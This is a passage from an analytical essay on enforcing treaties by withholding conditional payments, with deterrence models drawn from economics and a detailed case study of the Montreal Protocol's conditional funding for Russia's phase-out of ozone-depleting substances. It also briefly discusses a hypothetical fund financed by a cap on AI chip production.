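# Withholding Payments to Enforce Treaties, and Whether It Could Deter Covert AI Chip Production or Training

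## What does it mean to enforce a treaty by withholding money?

Some treaties pay states to carry out their obligations and stop the payments when they fail to. Suppose a government agrees to close the factories that make a banned chemical, and an international fund promises it $100 million in four equal instalments. The fund pays the first at signing, the second once a committee of other states has accepted the government's production figures, the third once inspectors have seen the first plants dismantled, and the fourth once production has reached zero. If inspectors find a plant still running, the fund withholds the next $25 million until the government fixes the problem. An international environmental fund planned its grants to Russia in roughly this way in the mid-1990s. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) describes a series of projects in three parts, with money for each part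 due only once Russia had met stated conditions.

Disbursement is the release of money that a fund has already approved or promised. A tranche is one instalment of a grant or loan, which the fund releases when the recipient meets the conditions for it. Conditionality means making payment depend on what the recipient does, and a clawback is a demand that the recipient return money after a violation. A noncompliance procedure is a treaty's own process for reviewing and responding to a party's failure to meet its obligations. This process often produces the finding that the fund acts on.

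"Cutting off" a state's money can mean several acts that differ in severity. The mildest is refusing to approve new money. This is easy for the fund to do, and a state rarely has a legal claim to a grant that nobody has approved. A fund may describe such a refusal as a suspension. In 1995 the fund in the Russian case "suspended approval" of further ozone projects while it reconsidered which countries were eligible, but in the sense used here it was refusing new money.

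Suspending approved money puts more pressure on a government, because it has planned around the money and contractors may be halfway through converting a plant. A suspension is also easy to reverse, which gives the government a reason to fix the problem quickly. But it may stall the project that would have ended the violation.

Clawback is the hardest to carry out, since the fund no longer holds the money and cannot force a sovereign state to return it. In practice the fund would probably have to deduct the debt from later payments, which works only while later payments remain. In the example above, once the fund has paid the third tranche, $75 million is out of its reach and it has $25 million left to withhold. Whether $25 million is enough to deter cheating depends on how much the state would gain by cheating and how likely it is to be caught.

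### Who pays, who receives and who decides

The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in 1987, obliges its parties to phase out ozone-depleting substances (ODS) such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) required industrialised countries to end their CFC consumption by the start of 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential, and gave developing countries longer. The Meeting of the Parties, in which every member state has a seat, makes the decisions.

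The Multilateral Fund is the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries. Industrialised parties pay into it, an Executive Committee approves the projects, and the World Bank and three United Nations agencies carry them out. Donors have not always paid what they agreed to. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, counted $119 million outstanding, or 22% of agreed contributions. He noted that the parties had deliberately left the legal status of contributions vague. Most donors regarded them as binding, but the United States regarded them as voluntary.

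The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which made the grants to Russia, is a separate fund that governments set up with two United Nations agencies and the World Bank. It pays the extra cost to a country of running a project that benefits the global environment. A Council of 32 members, each representing a government or a group of governments, approves the projects. The GEF's ozone funding went mainly to the former Soviet bloc, because most of those countries did not count as developing and so could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The GEF has no formal role in the Protocol.

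The International Monetary Fund (IMF) makes loans, while the other two mostly give money. Member governments pay subscriptions, and a member that runs short of foreign currency can borrow. An Executive Board approves each loan and its release in tranches. Because the conditions concern the borrower's economic policy, the IMF is more useful as evidence about conditional funding than as a model for a treaty fund. *On Compliance*, by the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993), traces the rule that borrowing may depend on a member's economic performance to a 1952 board decision.

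### The legal footing

If one state breaks a treaty, another needs a legal ground to stop performing its own side in response. The general ground is Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties begin, operate and end (text published by the British foreign ministry, FCDO 1980). Article 60 covers a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty with many parties, the others may suspend all or part of the treaty in their relations with the defaulting state only if they all agree. A party may suspend alone if the breach specially affects it, or if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example of the second case.

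Suspension under Article 60 is an awkward tool for a fund. Unanimity is hard to get. A state that invokes the article must notify the others and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency, and any objection sends the matter into dispute settlement. Under Article 72, suspension also releases both sides from their obligations to each other while it lasts, so parties that suspended a whole treaty against a violator would free it from the limits it had just broken. They would want to suspend only the payments and keep the limits in force.

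Article 60 allows that, because it does not override a treaty's own provisions for a breach. The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted such provisions. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure*, one party can raise doubts about another, the Secretariat can report a problem it notices, or a party can report itself. The Implementation Committee, ten parties elected by the Meeting of the Parties for two-year terms, reviews the case, looks for an "amicable solution" and sends recommendations to the Meeting, which decides. Victor found that up to 1995 the Meeting had never departed substantially from the Committee's advice. The Committee may gather information on a state's territory only at that state's invitation, which is a serious limit when the state has something to hide.

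At Copenhagen in November 1992 the parties also agreed on how the Meeting might respond to a case. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* has three entries: assistance, including financial assistance; cautions; and suspension of specific rights and privileges under the Protocol, including those concerning trade and the financial mechanism.

Victor thought that the list had changed no party's behaviour and never would. Werksman, writing in the same year, considered its suspension clause the only available legal basis for the trade limits that the parties had just placed on Russia. Both may be right, since a clause can provide a legal basis for a measure without deterring anyone beforehand. A fund can often withhold money without such a clause. If it has promised a tranche only once a committee is satisfied, it owes nothing until then, so keeping the money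 suspends no right. This is probably the main legal advantage of writing conditions into each grant.

States do not always want even this much enforcement. The rules of the Paris Agreement on climate change forbid its compliance committee from imposing penalties or sanctions, according to *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy*. The older Montreal procedure still allows suspension.

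### Incapacity or calculation

Whether withholding money from a violator makes sense depends on why states violate treaties, which scholars disagree about. Chayes and Chayes hold that deliberate cheating is rare. They argue that officials follow established rules by habit, because reopening every commitment takes time and staff, and that a treaty governments have bargained over already reflects their interests to some degree. When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes suspect that the text was ambiguous, the state lacked the capacity to do what it promised, or the social and economic changes the treaty called for needed more time.

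Chayes and Chayes illustrate ambiguity with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which required certain radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and it was arguable whether this broke the rule. The United States alleged many Soviet violations, but Chayes and Chayes treat only one as beyond argument, a radar near Krasnoyarsk some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. They regard military and economic sanctions as costly, difficult to organise and of doubtful effect. Their approach, now known as the managerial view, relies instead on clearer rules, practical help and more openness about what each state is doing. They acknowledge that it starts from an assumption, since nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general.

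*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance is mostly good but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. States choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to choose ones they can easily keep. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They focus on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating and the heavier the punishment needed to stop it.

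They illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Under the assumed payoffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to hold both countries to a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot hold them to a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper cuts are harder to enforce because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

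As evidence of deliberate cheating, they cite Japan's serious and often secret violations of the naval limits that the great powers agreed at Washington in the 1920s. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, which neither vague drafting nor a lack of means can explain. By contrast, they consider the Montreal Protocol shallow, partly because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification.

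Downs and colleagues admit that showing compliance figures may mislead does not show that punishment works. The arms treaties of the late Cold War also pose a problem for their argument, because they made deep cuts and had no enforcement provisions. They reply that the Soviet system, whose behaviour would serve as the benchmark, soon ceased to exist, which is a reasonable answer but not a decisive one. Their point about selection is stronger. If a new treaty would require states to give up something they badly want, a good record under undemanding treaties is weak evidence that they will comply.

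Depth can also vary between parties to the same treaty. The Montreal Protocol may have required little of countries whose industries were already moving away from CFCs, but by Victor's account it required Russia, Belarus and Ukraine to carry out costly projects that they could not complete without foreign money.

Conditional funding combines both approaches. The payment addresses incapacity, as Chayes and Chayes would advise, by covering the cost of new equipment or a working data-collection system. Withholding the next installment is the kind of punishment that Downs and colleagues think deep treaties need. Victor's study of the Implementation Committee supports the combination. Questioning and publicity were enough where compliance was easy, but harder cases progressed when economic or political pressure backed up the questions. Mauritania, for instance, had not reported its basic data,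 and the threat of losing its money from the Multilateral Fund brought almost immediate results. Victor concludes that "soft" management works better with a "hard" edge, though this rests on a handful of cases, and reporting data is a small demand.

The two halves can also conflict. Withholding money from a government that is trying to comply but failing takes away its means of complying, so somebody has to judge whether a given failure comes from inability or from choice. A fuller version of the noncompliance procedure, also published by the Ozone Secretariat, gives the Committee the job of identifying the possible causes of each case. Victor adds that the threat does not work against a state that receives no money from the fund, and that pressing it too hard could drive recipients to make ODS outside the treaty.

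### A fund paid from AI chips

One proposal would apply the same method to artificial intelligence. AI chips are specialised processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run AI models. If governments agreed on a global cap on the production of these chips, buyers would compete for a fixed supply and the price would rise. The scarcity rent is the part of the price above production cost that exists because supply is capped. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip would sell at its production cost of $10,000 without a cap and at $30,000 with one. The rent is then $20,000 a chip, or $20 billion a year on a million chips. Most of that money would normally go to whoever held the right to produce. Governments could instead collect it, by auctioning production permits or charging a levy, and pay it in instalments to states that keep to the treaty. A state would lose its share if inspectors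 found it making chips or training AI models in secret. No such fund exists. A state able to build a hidden chip factory would also need little help to comply, so the scheme would have to rely mostly on the threat of lost payments rather than on the help the money buys.

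## When is the threat of losing payments large enough to deter cheating?

A state that expects yearly payments from a fund is much like someone who has posted a bond. If inspectors catch it breaking the treaty, it forfeits the payments still to come. The threat deters cheating if that loss, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is bigger than the gain from cheating.

The idea comes from economists studying what keeps officials and sellers honest. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked what a government should pay officials who might take bribes. Suppose a bribe is worth $10,000 and an official who takes it has a one-in-four chance of dismissal. To deter the official, the job has to be worth at least $40,000 more to them than their next best one. Paying that much is expensive, but the government can recoup the cost by charging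 new officials an entrance fee.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) applies similar reasoning to goods whose quality buyers cannot judge in advance. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, a seller loses nothing when disappointed customers leave, so it profits by cheating them. Sellers stay honest only if the price includes a premium, which Klein and Leffler call "protection money", and the future premiums are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Likewise, a state would lose nothing by forfeiting treaty-fund grants that only just cover its costs of complying.

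Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, treat a worker's deferred pay as a trust fund that the worker loses if fired. To deter shirking, the fund must be at least as large as the gain from shirking divided by the chance of detection. If a worker gains $100 a day by shirking and has a 1% chance each day of getting caught, the fund must hold at least $10,000.

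### The condition for a state

Suppose a state receives a payment p at the start of each year. If it violates the treaty, it gains g a year, including any compliance costs it avoids. Inspectors detect a violation with probability q each year, and detection ends the payments for good. The state discounts the future, so a dollar next year is worth δ dollars now.

If the state always complies, it receives p every year. The present value of these payments is p + δp + δ²p + … = p/(1−δ).

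Suppose first that detection also ends the violation, perhaps because inspectors dismantle the hidden plant. A violating state gets p + g this year. With probability 1−q it escapes detection and faces the same prospects next year, and otherwise it gets nothing more. If V is the value of violating, then V = p + g + δ(1−q)V, which gives V = (p + g)/(1−δ+δq). Compliance pays when p/(1−δ) is at least as large as V, and this simplifies to:

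p ≥ g(1−δ)/(δq)

The same condition can be written as δp/(1−δ) ≥ g/q. The left side is the bond, the present value of all payments from next year on. The right side is the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection, as in Akerlof and Katz. With δ = 0.9, the bond is worth nine times the yearly payment.

Now suppose that the state, once caught, carries on openly. It loses the payments but keeps g, so it collects g every year whether or not anyone catches it. Violating is then worth g/(1−δ) + p/(1−δ+δq), and compliance pays when:

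p ≥ g[1 + (1−δ)/(δq)]

The fund now has to pay an extra g every year, because its payments must be worth more than the violation. Even if inspections always detect cheating, the required payment is still 1.11g when δ = 0.9.

The table gives the required yearly payment for δ = 0.9.

| Detection probability per year (q) | Average wait for detection | Payment needed if detection ends the violation | Payment needed if the state carries on openly |
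|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.22g | 1.22g |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 1.11g | 2.11g |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 5.56g | 6.56g |

If a state gains $1 billion a year from violating the treaty, a fund with good inspectors can deter it by paying it about $220 million a year, provided that detection stops the violation. If the chance of detection is 2%, the fund would have to pay about $5.6 billion a year to each state that would gain that much from violating.

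A second sanction, such as a trade ban, would remove the extra g from the required payment if it made open violation unprofitable. This would cut the payment by more than 80% at q = 0.5, where detection is good, but by only about 15% at q = 0.02. When detection is poor, better inspection reduces the payment more, since raising q from 0.02 to 0.1 cuts it by about two-thirds even if the state can keep violating openly.

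In theory, a treaty fund could skip most inspection and rely on an enormous bond. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, show that in the simplest economic models, employers do best by demanding large bonds from their staff and spending almost nothing on monitoring them. Real employers do the opposite. In 1985, 168 large American retailers spent about 0.42% of their revenue on guarding against theft and other losses. Dickens and colleagues think the most likely reasons are legal limits on penalties in contracts and the damage that harsh punishment does to morale. When the bond is limited, an employer has to pay higher wages, monitor more closely or do both, and a treaty fund with a finite budget faces the same choice.

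The results also depend on how patient the government is. A leader who expects to lose office soon may care little about payments a decade away. Lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the payment needed at q = 0.1 from 1.11g to 4.29g, even if detection ends the violation. These figures also assume that the gain from cheating arrives year by year, so a one-time prize, such as a single AI training run, would need a different calculation.

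### Mistaken findings

So far inspectors have never accused an innocent state. Suppose they do so with probability f each year, and that a state they wrongly accuse loses its payments for good and gets nothing afterwards. Complying is now worth less, and the condition, if detection ends the violation, becomes:

p ≥ g(1−δ+δf)/[δ(q−f)]

With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, a false-accusation rate of 2% a year raises the required payment from 1.11g to 1.64g. With q = 0.02, a 1% rate more than doubles the required payment, from 5.56g to 12.1g. If inspectors accuse innocent states as often as guilty ones, no payment is large enough. Raising q by accepting weaker evidence is therefore risky, because it can also lead to more false accusations. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017) find in *Carrots vs. Sticks* that, in a simple model, such errors weaken rewards and penalties equally, so switching to fines would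 not solve the problem.

Some false accusations may be deliberate. Dickens and colleagues point out that an employer who holds a worker's bond gains by accusing the worker of shirking and keeping the money. Sending forfeited bonds to a charity only partly helps, since the employer can still threaten to forfeit the bond unless the worker accepts a lower wage. Similarly, governments that control whether a state is found noncompliant could threaten such a finding to extract an unrelated concession, even if the withheld money went elsewhere. A state that foresees this will value the promised payments less.

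### Payers who do not follow through

The condition also assumes that detection ends the payments. If payers stop paying after only one in five detected violations, and the state can otherwise go back to cheating, a detection probability of 0.5 deters no better than a probability of 0.1 would if payments always stopped. The required payment then rises from 0.22g to 1.11g.

Foreign aid gives some reason to worry about this. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done*, examined about 200 structural adjustment programmes, which tie money to economic reforms. The share of the committed money that donors paid out had no correlation with whether the recipient carried out the reforms. (IMF lending has its own record of conditions and suspended loans.)

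*The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson 2006) traces the problem to how aid agencies work. An agency usually commits money to a country or project before deciding whether to pay it out. By then it often has no other use for the money, so withholding it saves the agency nothing, and unspent funds may lead to a smaller budget next year. Staff also have little reason to object to paying. In interviews Svensson cites from the Swedish aid agency, only 2% of respondents said that promotion depended on how well a person's past projects had performed.

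Svensson's remedy is to commit one sum to a group of recipients and divide it according to how well each performs. Money withheld from one country can then go to another. In a treaty fund, this would also give complying states a reason to demand enforcement, though they would gain from false accusations too. Svensson acknowledges that recipients might collude and that agency managers might resist losing their discretion.

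Another approach is to give the decision to someone more willing to withhold payment. In aid, a donor that cares about poverty is reluctant to cut off a poor country, and the recipient knows it. *When Is Foreign Aid Policy Credible* (Svensson 1995) finds that both sides may do better if the donor delegates to an agency that is less averse to poverty. *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness* (Candel-Sánchez 2014) argues that financial sanctions on donors could make their conditions more credible. It is uncertain how far all this applies to a security treaty. Payers who fear the violation would have a stronger motive to enforce than an aid agency has, but they may also hesitate to provoke the state they have caught.

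Payers can also fail to pay a state that has complied. The arrears Victor counted in the Multilateral Fund show that this risk is real. If a state expects a 10% chance each year that the fund will collapse, it values next year's payment at 0.81 of its face value instead of 0.9. At q = 0.1, the required payment then roughly doubles, from 1.11g to 2.35g. A fund with unreliable payers therefore has to promise more money, which may make default more likely.

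### Renegotiation and threats to violate

After a violation, both sides may want a new deal, because the payers want the violator back under the treaty's limits and the violator wants its money. The threat of a permanent cutoff is therefore hard to believe, and a state deciding whether to cheat may expect a suspension of only a few years.

Letting payments resume after a violation weakens the threat considerably. With δ = 0.9, losing the payments forever costs the state nine times the yearly payment, but losing them for three years costs only 2.44 times that payment. At q = 0.1, the required payment rises from 1.11g to 4.10g, even if the state stops violating once inspectors catch it. However, letting payments resume also limits the harm from a mistaken finding and gives a state that inspectors have caught a reason to cooperate. A fixed suspension that cannot be shortened at anyone's discretion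 might keep some of both benefits, though payers could still vote to change the rule.

A state can also threaten to violate the treaty unless the fund pays it more. By violating openly, the state would gain g a year but lose its yearly payment p, so in this model the threat is credible only if g is larger than p. A fund that pays 1.22g a year can ignore the threat. If a fund pays only 0.22g because it assumes that detection will end any violation, the threat becomes credible once the state believes it could keep violating openly.

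In practice the payers do not know g, and a state can exaggerate it or increase it by building facilities that would make a violation more profitable. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest describe a related difficulty in setting the baseline when paying for less pollution. Rewards also draw more participants into the rewarded activity. A treaty fund could base payments on each state's capacity in some year before negotiations began, so that new facilities earned nothing. But then a state that became capable of violating later would receive little, and so would have little to lose by cheating.

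### Escrow and back-loaded payments

An escrow account, in which a third party holds money until a condition is met, puts part of the bond in place from the start. If g = $1 billion and q = 0.1, the state must have $10 billion at stake to be deterred. If detection ends the violation, deterrence without escrow requires payments of $1.11 billion a year. That falls to about $560 million a year if the state deposits $5 billion, earns interest on it and forfeits it when caught. If the state could continue the violation openly after being caught, a $10 billion deposit would reduce the required payment from $2.11 billion a year to $1 billion.

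The deposit works like Becker and Stigler's entrance fee, and it costs the payers little because the state puts up its own money. But governments may refuse to hand over billions to an institution that could accuse them falsely. The payers could avoid this objection by funding the account themselves, but they would need a large sum up front.

Back-loading means holding payments until late in the agreement. Suppose a fund has $10 billion for a ten-year treaty, g is $500 million and q is 0.1, so the state needs to have $5 billion at stake. If the fund pays $1 billion at the start of each year, the remaining money drops below $5 billion in the sixth year, and after the last payment in the tenth year the state has no payments left to lose. If the fund instead holds everything until inspectors have cleared the final year, the full $10 billion is at stake throughout, leaving interest aside.

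Even generous payments can fail to deter cheating if everyone knows when they will end. Klein and Leffler note that a seller in its last period of business will cheat because it has no future sales to protect. Customers who foresee this won't pay the premium that rewards honesty in that period, so the seller has no reason to stay honest in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. Premiums can still keep a seller honest if buyers do not know when it will leave the market. A treaty fund can avoid the problem by having no fixed end date or by holding a large final payment until after the last inspection.

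Back-loading payments that only cover compliance costs cannot replace an up-front bond. Suppose compliance costs a state $1 billion a year, and the fund compensates it by putting $1 billion a year into a locked account. If the state can leave the treaty when caught and the chance of detection, q, is 0.1, it needs $10 billion at stake to be deterred. The account takes ten years to reach that amount, and until then the state expects to gain by cheating. Akerlof and Katz find the same problem with workers, who will shirk early in their careers if their total pay is no better than what they could earn elsewhere. To prevent this without an up-front bond, the employer has to add a premium equal to the gain from shirking divided by the chance of detection. In the example, the fund would have to promise an extra $10 billion at the outset.

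Delaying payment also makes the payer's credibility more important, since a state that has complied for ten years may find that the money isn't there. Placing the money with an independent trustee in advance largely removes that risk. But it doesn't help a state that needs the money now to close factories or install monitoring equipment, or a leader who expects a successor to collect the reward.

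### The cost of paying everyone who complies

Threatening a fine may cost less than paying for compliance. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest observe that a $100 reward for complying and a $100 penalty for violating can create the same incentive. But the reward must be paid to everyone who complies, while a penalty that deters violations doesn't have to be imposed, so the same threat can be used again.

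If 20 states could each gain $1 billion a year by violating the treaty, q = 0.1, and detection ends the violation, deterring them all with payments would cost about $22 billion a year for as long as the treaty lasts. This is a transfer rather than a loss to the world as a whole, but the payers still have to raise the money. A credible threat to fine each violator $10 billion would deter them equally well, and while everyone complied, the only costs would be inspections and keeping the threat credible. If the states could not coordinate and knew in what order they would face punishment, the enforcers might need only enough power to punish one of them at a time.

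Payments that continue until inspectors catch a violation are especially wasteful. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest call such a payment an annullable carrot and compare it with an ordinary reward, which goes only to those whom inspectors have checked and found compliant. If inspectors check 10% of a group in which 20% are violators, the ordinary reward goes to 8% of the group and the annullable one to 98%, including the 18% who are unchecked violators. In the treaty model with q = 0.02, a cheating state collects payments for 50 years on average.

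Annullable rewards still have two advantages over ordinary ones. They give the payer a motive to inspect, because finding a violation saves it money, whereas a payer offering an ordinary reward owes nothing without an inspection and so has a motive to skip it. They also suit cases in which evidence can prove guilt but never innocence. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest give the example of corruption, and hidden factories are probably another, since a search that finds none may have missed them.

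Sovereignty matters more than either of these. Unlike a citizen, whom a government can fine without consent, a state can refuse to sign a treaty that offers it only penalties. Payments give it a reason to join, and a fund can stop them without having to collect money from an unwilling state. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest also favour rewards where a rule requires much more of a few parties than of the rest, because penalties would leave those few much worse off.

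Ben-Shahar and Bradford (2012), in *Efficient Enforcement in International Law*, propose combining rewards and sanctions. Enforcers would commit a sum in advance, pay it to the target state if it complied, and otherwise spend it on sanctioning that state. Since the enforcers would spend the money either way, they would gain nothing by going back on the promise. Ben-Shahar and Bradford say the same money "works twice" and so doubles the incentive to comply. By Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's reasoning, the effect could be larger or smaller than that, because a dollar spent on sanctions may cost the target more or less than a dollar.

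## How did the Montreal Protocol use funding to bring Russia and Eastern Europe into compliance?

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over most of its factories for making CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals that put out fires. It also took over the obligation to stop making and using CFCs by 1 January 1996, the deadline for industrialised countries. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) on its Russian ozone project estimates that the country made about 74,500 ODP tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 1992, a tenth of the world total. (An ODP tonne is a tonne adjusted for how much damage the chemical does to ozone.)

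Russia met the Protocol's limits up to 1995, but Werksman notes that it did so because its industry had collapsed, as Russia admitted. Its factories still used ozone-depleting chemicals. To comply from 1996, Russia would have to cut industrial output or import expensive substitutes, unless somebody paid to convert the factories.

Russia first warned the other parties in October 1994. In May 1995, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine said in a joint statement that they might not meet their obligations, and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, followed it with a letter. The statement asked for relief but did not invoke the noncompliance procedure. The Implementation Committee still treated it as a self-reported submission, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (August 1995).

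Werksman calls this a bold step. It opened a formal case without any state having to accuse Russia, and Russia did not object. Russia and Bulgaria were both members of the Committee at the time.

### The other four countries

The Committee took up Russia's case first. Russia was a major producer of the chemicals and its neighbours depended on it, while the other four countries were mainly consumers. Russia was also the only one of the five that had not reported its data. For each country, the table shows the delay that the Protocol's technical experts expected in 1995 (recorded by UNEP) and the amount the GEF later spent (calculated by the World Bank in 2004).

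| Country | Expected delay | GEF grant | Grant per ODP-weighted kilogram phased out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 4 years | $52.4 million | About $3 |
| Ukraine | About 4 years | $23.2 million | About $14 (estimate) |
| Belarus | About 4 years | $6.8 million | About $10 |
| Bulgaria | About 2 years | $9.7 million | About $27 |
| Poland | About 2 years | $5.9 million | About $7 |

Poland was the mildest case. Its data showed in 1995 that it was within the Protocol's limits, but it had not yet ratified the London Amendment, the 1990 agreement that extended the Protocol to more chemicals. The GEF gave ozone funding only to countries that had ratified the amendment, so the prospect of a grant may have given Poland a reason to ratify.

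The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009) found that the countries that joined the European Union, including Bulgaria and Poland, tended to pass ozone laws early and kept tightening them beyond what the Protocol required. In the former Soviet states outside the EU, including Belarus and Ukraine, weak legislation allowed consumption of these substances to exceed the Protocol's limits for many years. Ukraine's consumption fell after its GEF project began in 1998, apart from a rise in 2001, but by 2009 the evaluators could identify no ministry staff there who were actively managing the problem. EU membership probably did more than grants of a few million dollars to make the change last in Bulgaria and Poland.

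### Russia asks for five more years

Russia wanted up to five extra years, no new limits on its exports, and money. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol, and that the Soviet collapse, which was beyond its control, excused the delay. The first argument was weak because Russia had itself ratified the London Amendment in January 1992. Werksman thinks Russia made these arguments to win sympathy rather than to escape the treaty. Russia also owed the Multilateral Fund more than $54 million, and complained that it was now poorer than many of the countries the Fund was helping.

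The Committee answered that nothing in the Protocol allowed a later deadline for one party, and left the decision to the Meeting of the Parties. The technical experts expected a delay of up to four years if Russia got no help. They also acknowledged that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out by driving firms that depended on the chemicals out of business, but this could eliminate thousands of jobs across the region. So part of the purpose of the funding was to phase out the chemicals without bankrupting these firms.

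In November 1995 the Committee and the Russian delegation failed to agree on a package, mainly because of disputes over monitoring and trade. The Committee sent its draft to the Meeting of the Parties without Russia's full agreement, and in December the Meeting adopted it largely intact. Russia objected and demanded a vote. The Secretariat replied that, by the parties' established practice, a decision passed by consensus if only one party opposed it. The parties had overridden a lone objector only once before, on a technical matter. If they had required unanimity, Russia could have vetoed the conditions on its own funding.

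UNEP's *Decision VII/18* recommended international aid for Russia but required yearly progress reports, including details of trade. If questions arose about the reports or Russia's actions, disbursement was to be "contingent on the settlement of those problems with the Implementation Committee".

The decision also allowed Russia to export ozone-depleting substances to industrialised parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics, provided that nobody re-exported them. This implied a ban on sales to other industrialised countries. Werksman doubts whether the wording imposed any ban, though Russia afterwards behaved as if it had. Russia had to report its sales to developing countries, but the decision did not restrict them, although some of Russia's competitors in that market had wanted to stop them.

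Russia did not get its grace period, but the parties accepted that its phase-out would be gradual and would run well past 1996. In practice, they let Russia violate the treaty under supervision. Unlike under a formal extension, Russia remained answerable every year, with its funding at risk.

### How the Global Environment Facility released the money

The Meeting of the Parties could only recommend these conditions to the GEF, but the GEF's own rules put them into effect. Under those rules, a country that had entered the noncompliance procedure could receive ozone money only if the Implementation Committee and the Ozone Secretariat endorsed the funding. The committee could therefore hold up a grant even though it had no money of its own, and the GEF, which had no role in the treaty, could rely on the committee's judgement.

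The GEF planned to give Russia $60 million in three tranches of $8.6 million, $35 million and $16.4 million. The GEF included the first projects in its programme before the December 1995 meeting, on the understanding that Russia would present a phase-out plan and explain how it would deal with its debt to the Multilateral Fund.

In early 1996 the Committee reviewed Russia's latest answers and was still not satisfied. It supported the projects already proposed but said future ones should depend on further information. The GEF Council then approved the second tranche on the condition that the Ozone Secretariat first tell the GEF's chief executive that Russia had answered the Committee's questions satisfactorily. At that point about 86% of the planned grant was still in the later tranches, so Russia had a good deal to lose by not answering.

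It is hard to say how much this condition delayed the money, because the second group of investments would have taken time to prepare even if Russia had answered every question immediately. The World Bank, which ran the project, spent 1997 preparing and appraising these investments, and the GEF endorsed them in the first half of 1998.

The clearest effect was that Russia disclosed more. In August 1995 it had not reported its 1993 data or the other figures the Committee wanted. UNEP's *Decision IX/31* acknowledges that by 1997 Russia had supplied a detailed account of its trade for the previous year, including suppliers, recipient countries and delivery conditions. Some of the importing countries then clarified the details, which let the Committee partly check Russia's account.

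The World Bank also set conditions for each firm. The money went to factories rather than into the state budget, and each factory had to show that it could pay its own share of the investment. The World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999), a progress report and request for the third tranche, describes three cases. Birusa, once Russia's largest refrigerator maker, had almost stopped production in 1996, so the Bank postponed its grant. Sibiar, an aerosol manufacturer in Novosibirsk, struggled to show that it could finance its share, and the Bank cut its planned grant from $13.1 million to $8.7 million. Officials verified that Arnest, another aerosol maker, had stopped using CFCs and destroyed critical equipment before the Bank expected to pay out the last of the money.

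These checks kept money from firms that would probably have failed, rather than punishing a government for breaking a treaty. They also let the Bank make many small decisions without a diplomatic dispute. For example, it could refuse to fund Birusa without the Meeting of the Parties having to condemn Russia.

### The conditions after 1995

The Protocol's parties returned to the Russian case every year. In 1996, UNEP's *Decision VIII/25* recorded that Russia was in noncompliance and said that payments should still depend on further developments and on settling any problems with the Committee. It also told Russia to recycle more CFCs and make fewer new ones.

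The parties were friendlier to Russia in their 1997 decision. They noted that it had begun to control its exports in July 1996, and they asked the GEF to keep considering further help favourably. They also noted that Russia had exported new and reclaimed chemicals in 1996 to some industrialised and developing countries.

UNEP's *Decision X/26*, from 1998, set measurable targets for Russia, which was to consume no more than 6,280 ODP tonnes of the main CFCs in 1999 and stop producing CFCs and halons by 1 June 2000. As long as Russia was working towards and meeting these commitments, the parties would treat it as a party in good standing and it should continue to receive aid. If it failed, they would consider suspending its treaty rights, and they mentioned trade measures to cut off the supply of CFCs and halons, so Russia now risked losing trade as well as grants.

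The parties usually mixed warnings with praise, and some developing countries thought this far too lenient. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reported that at an August 1996 meeting, an Indian delegate complained of "kid-glove treatment" and Kenya called for a trade ban on Russia. Russia replied that nobody could impose sanctions because nobody had formally found it in noncompliance. Some critics had a commercial interest, such as a manager from an Indian chemical company whom the magazine quotes. Still, it was awkward that a country due to pay into the Multilateral Fund was receiving grants from another fund while breaking the rules.

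### Paying seven factories to close

The original project paid firms to stop using ozone-depleting substances but did nothing about the firms that made them. As long as Russian CFCs were cheap and plentiful, users had little reason to convert, and producers had no financial reason to stop selling CFCs.

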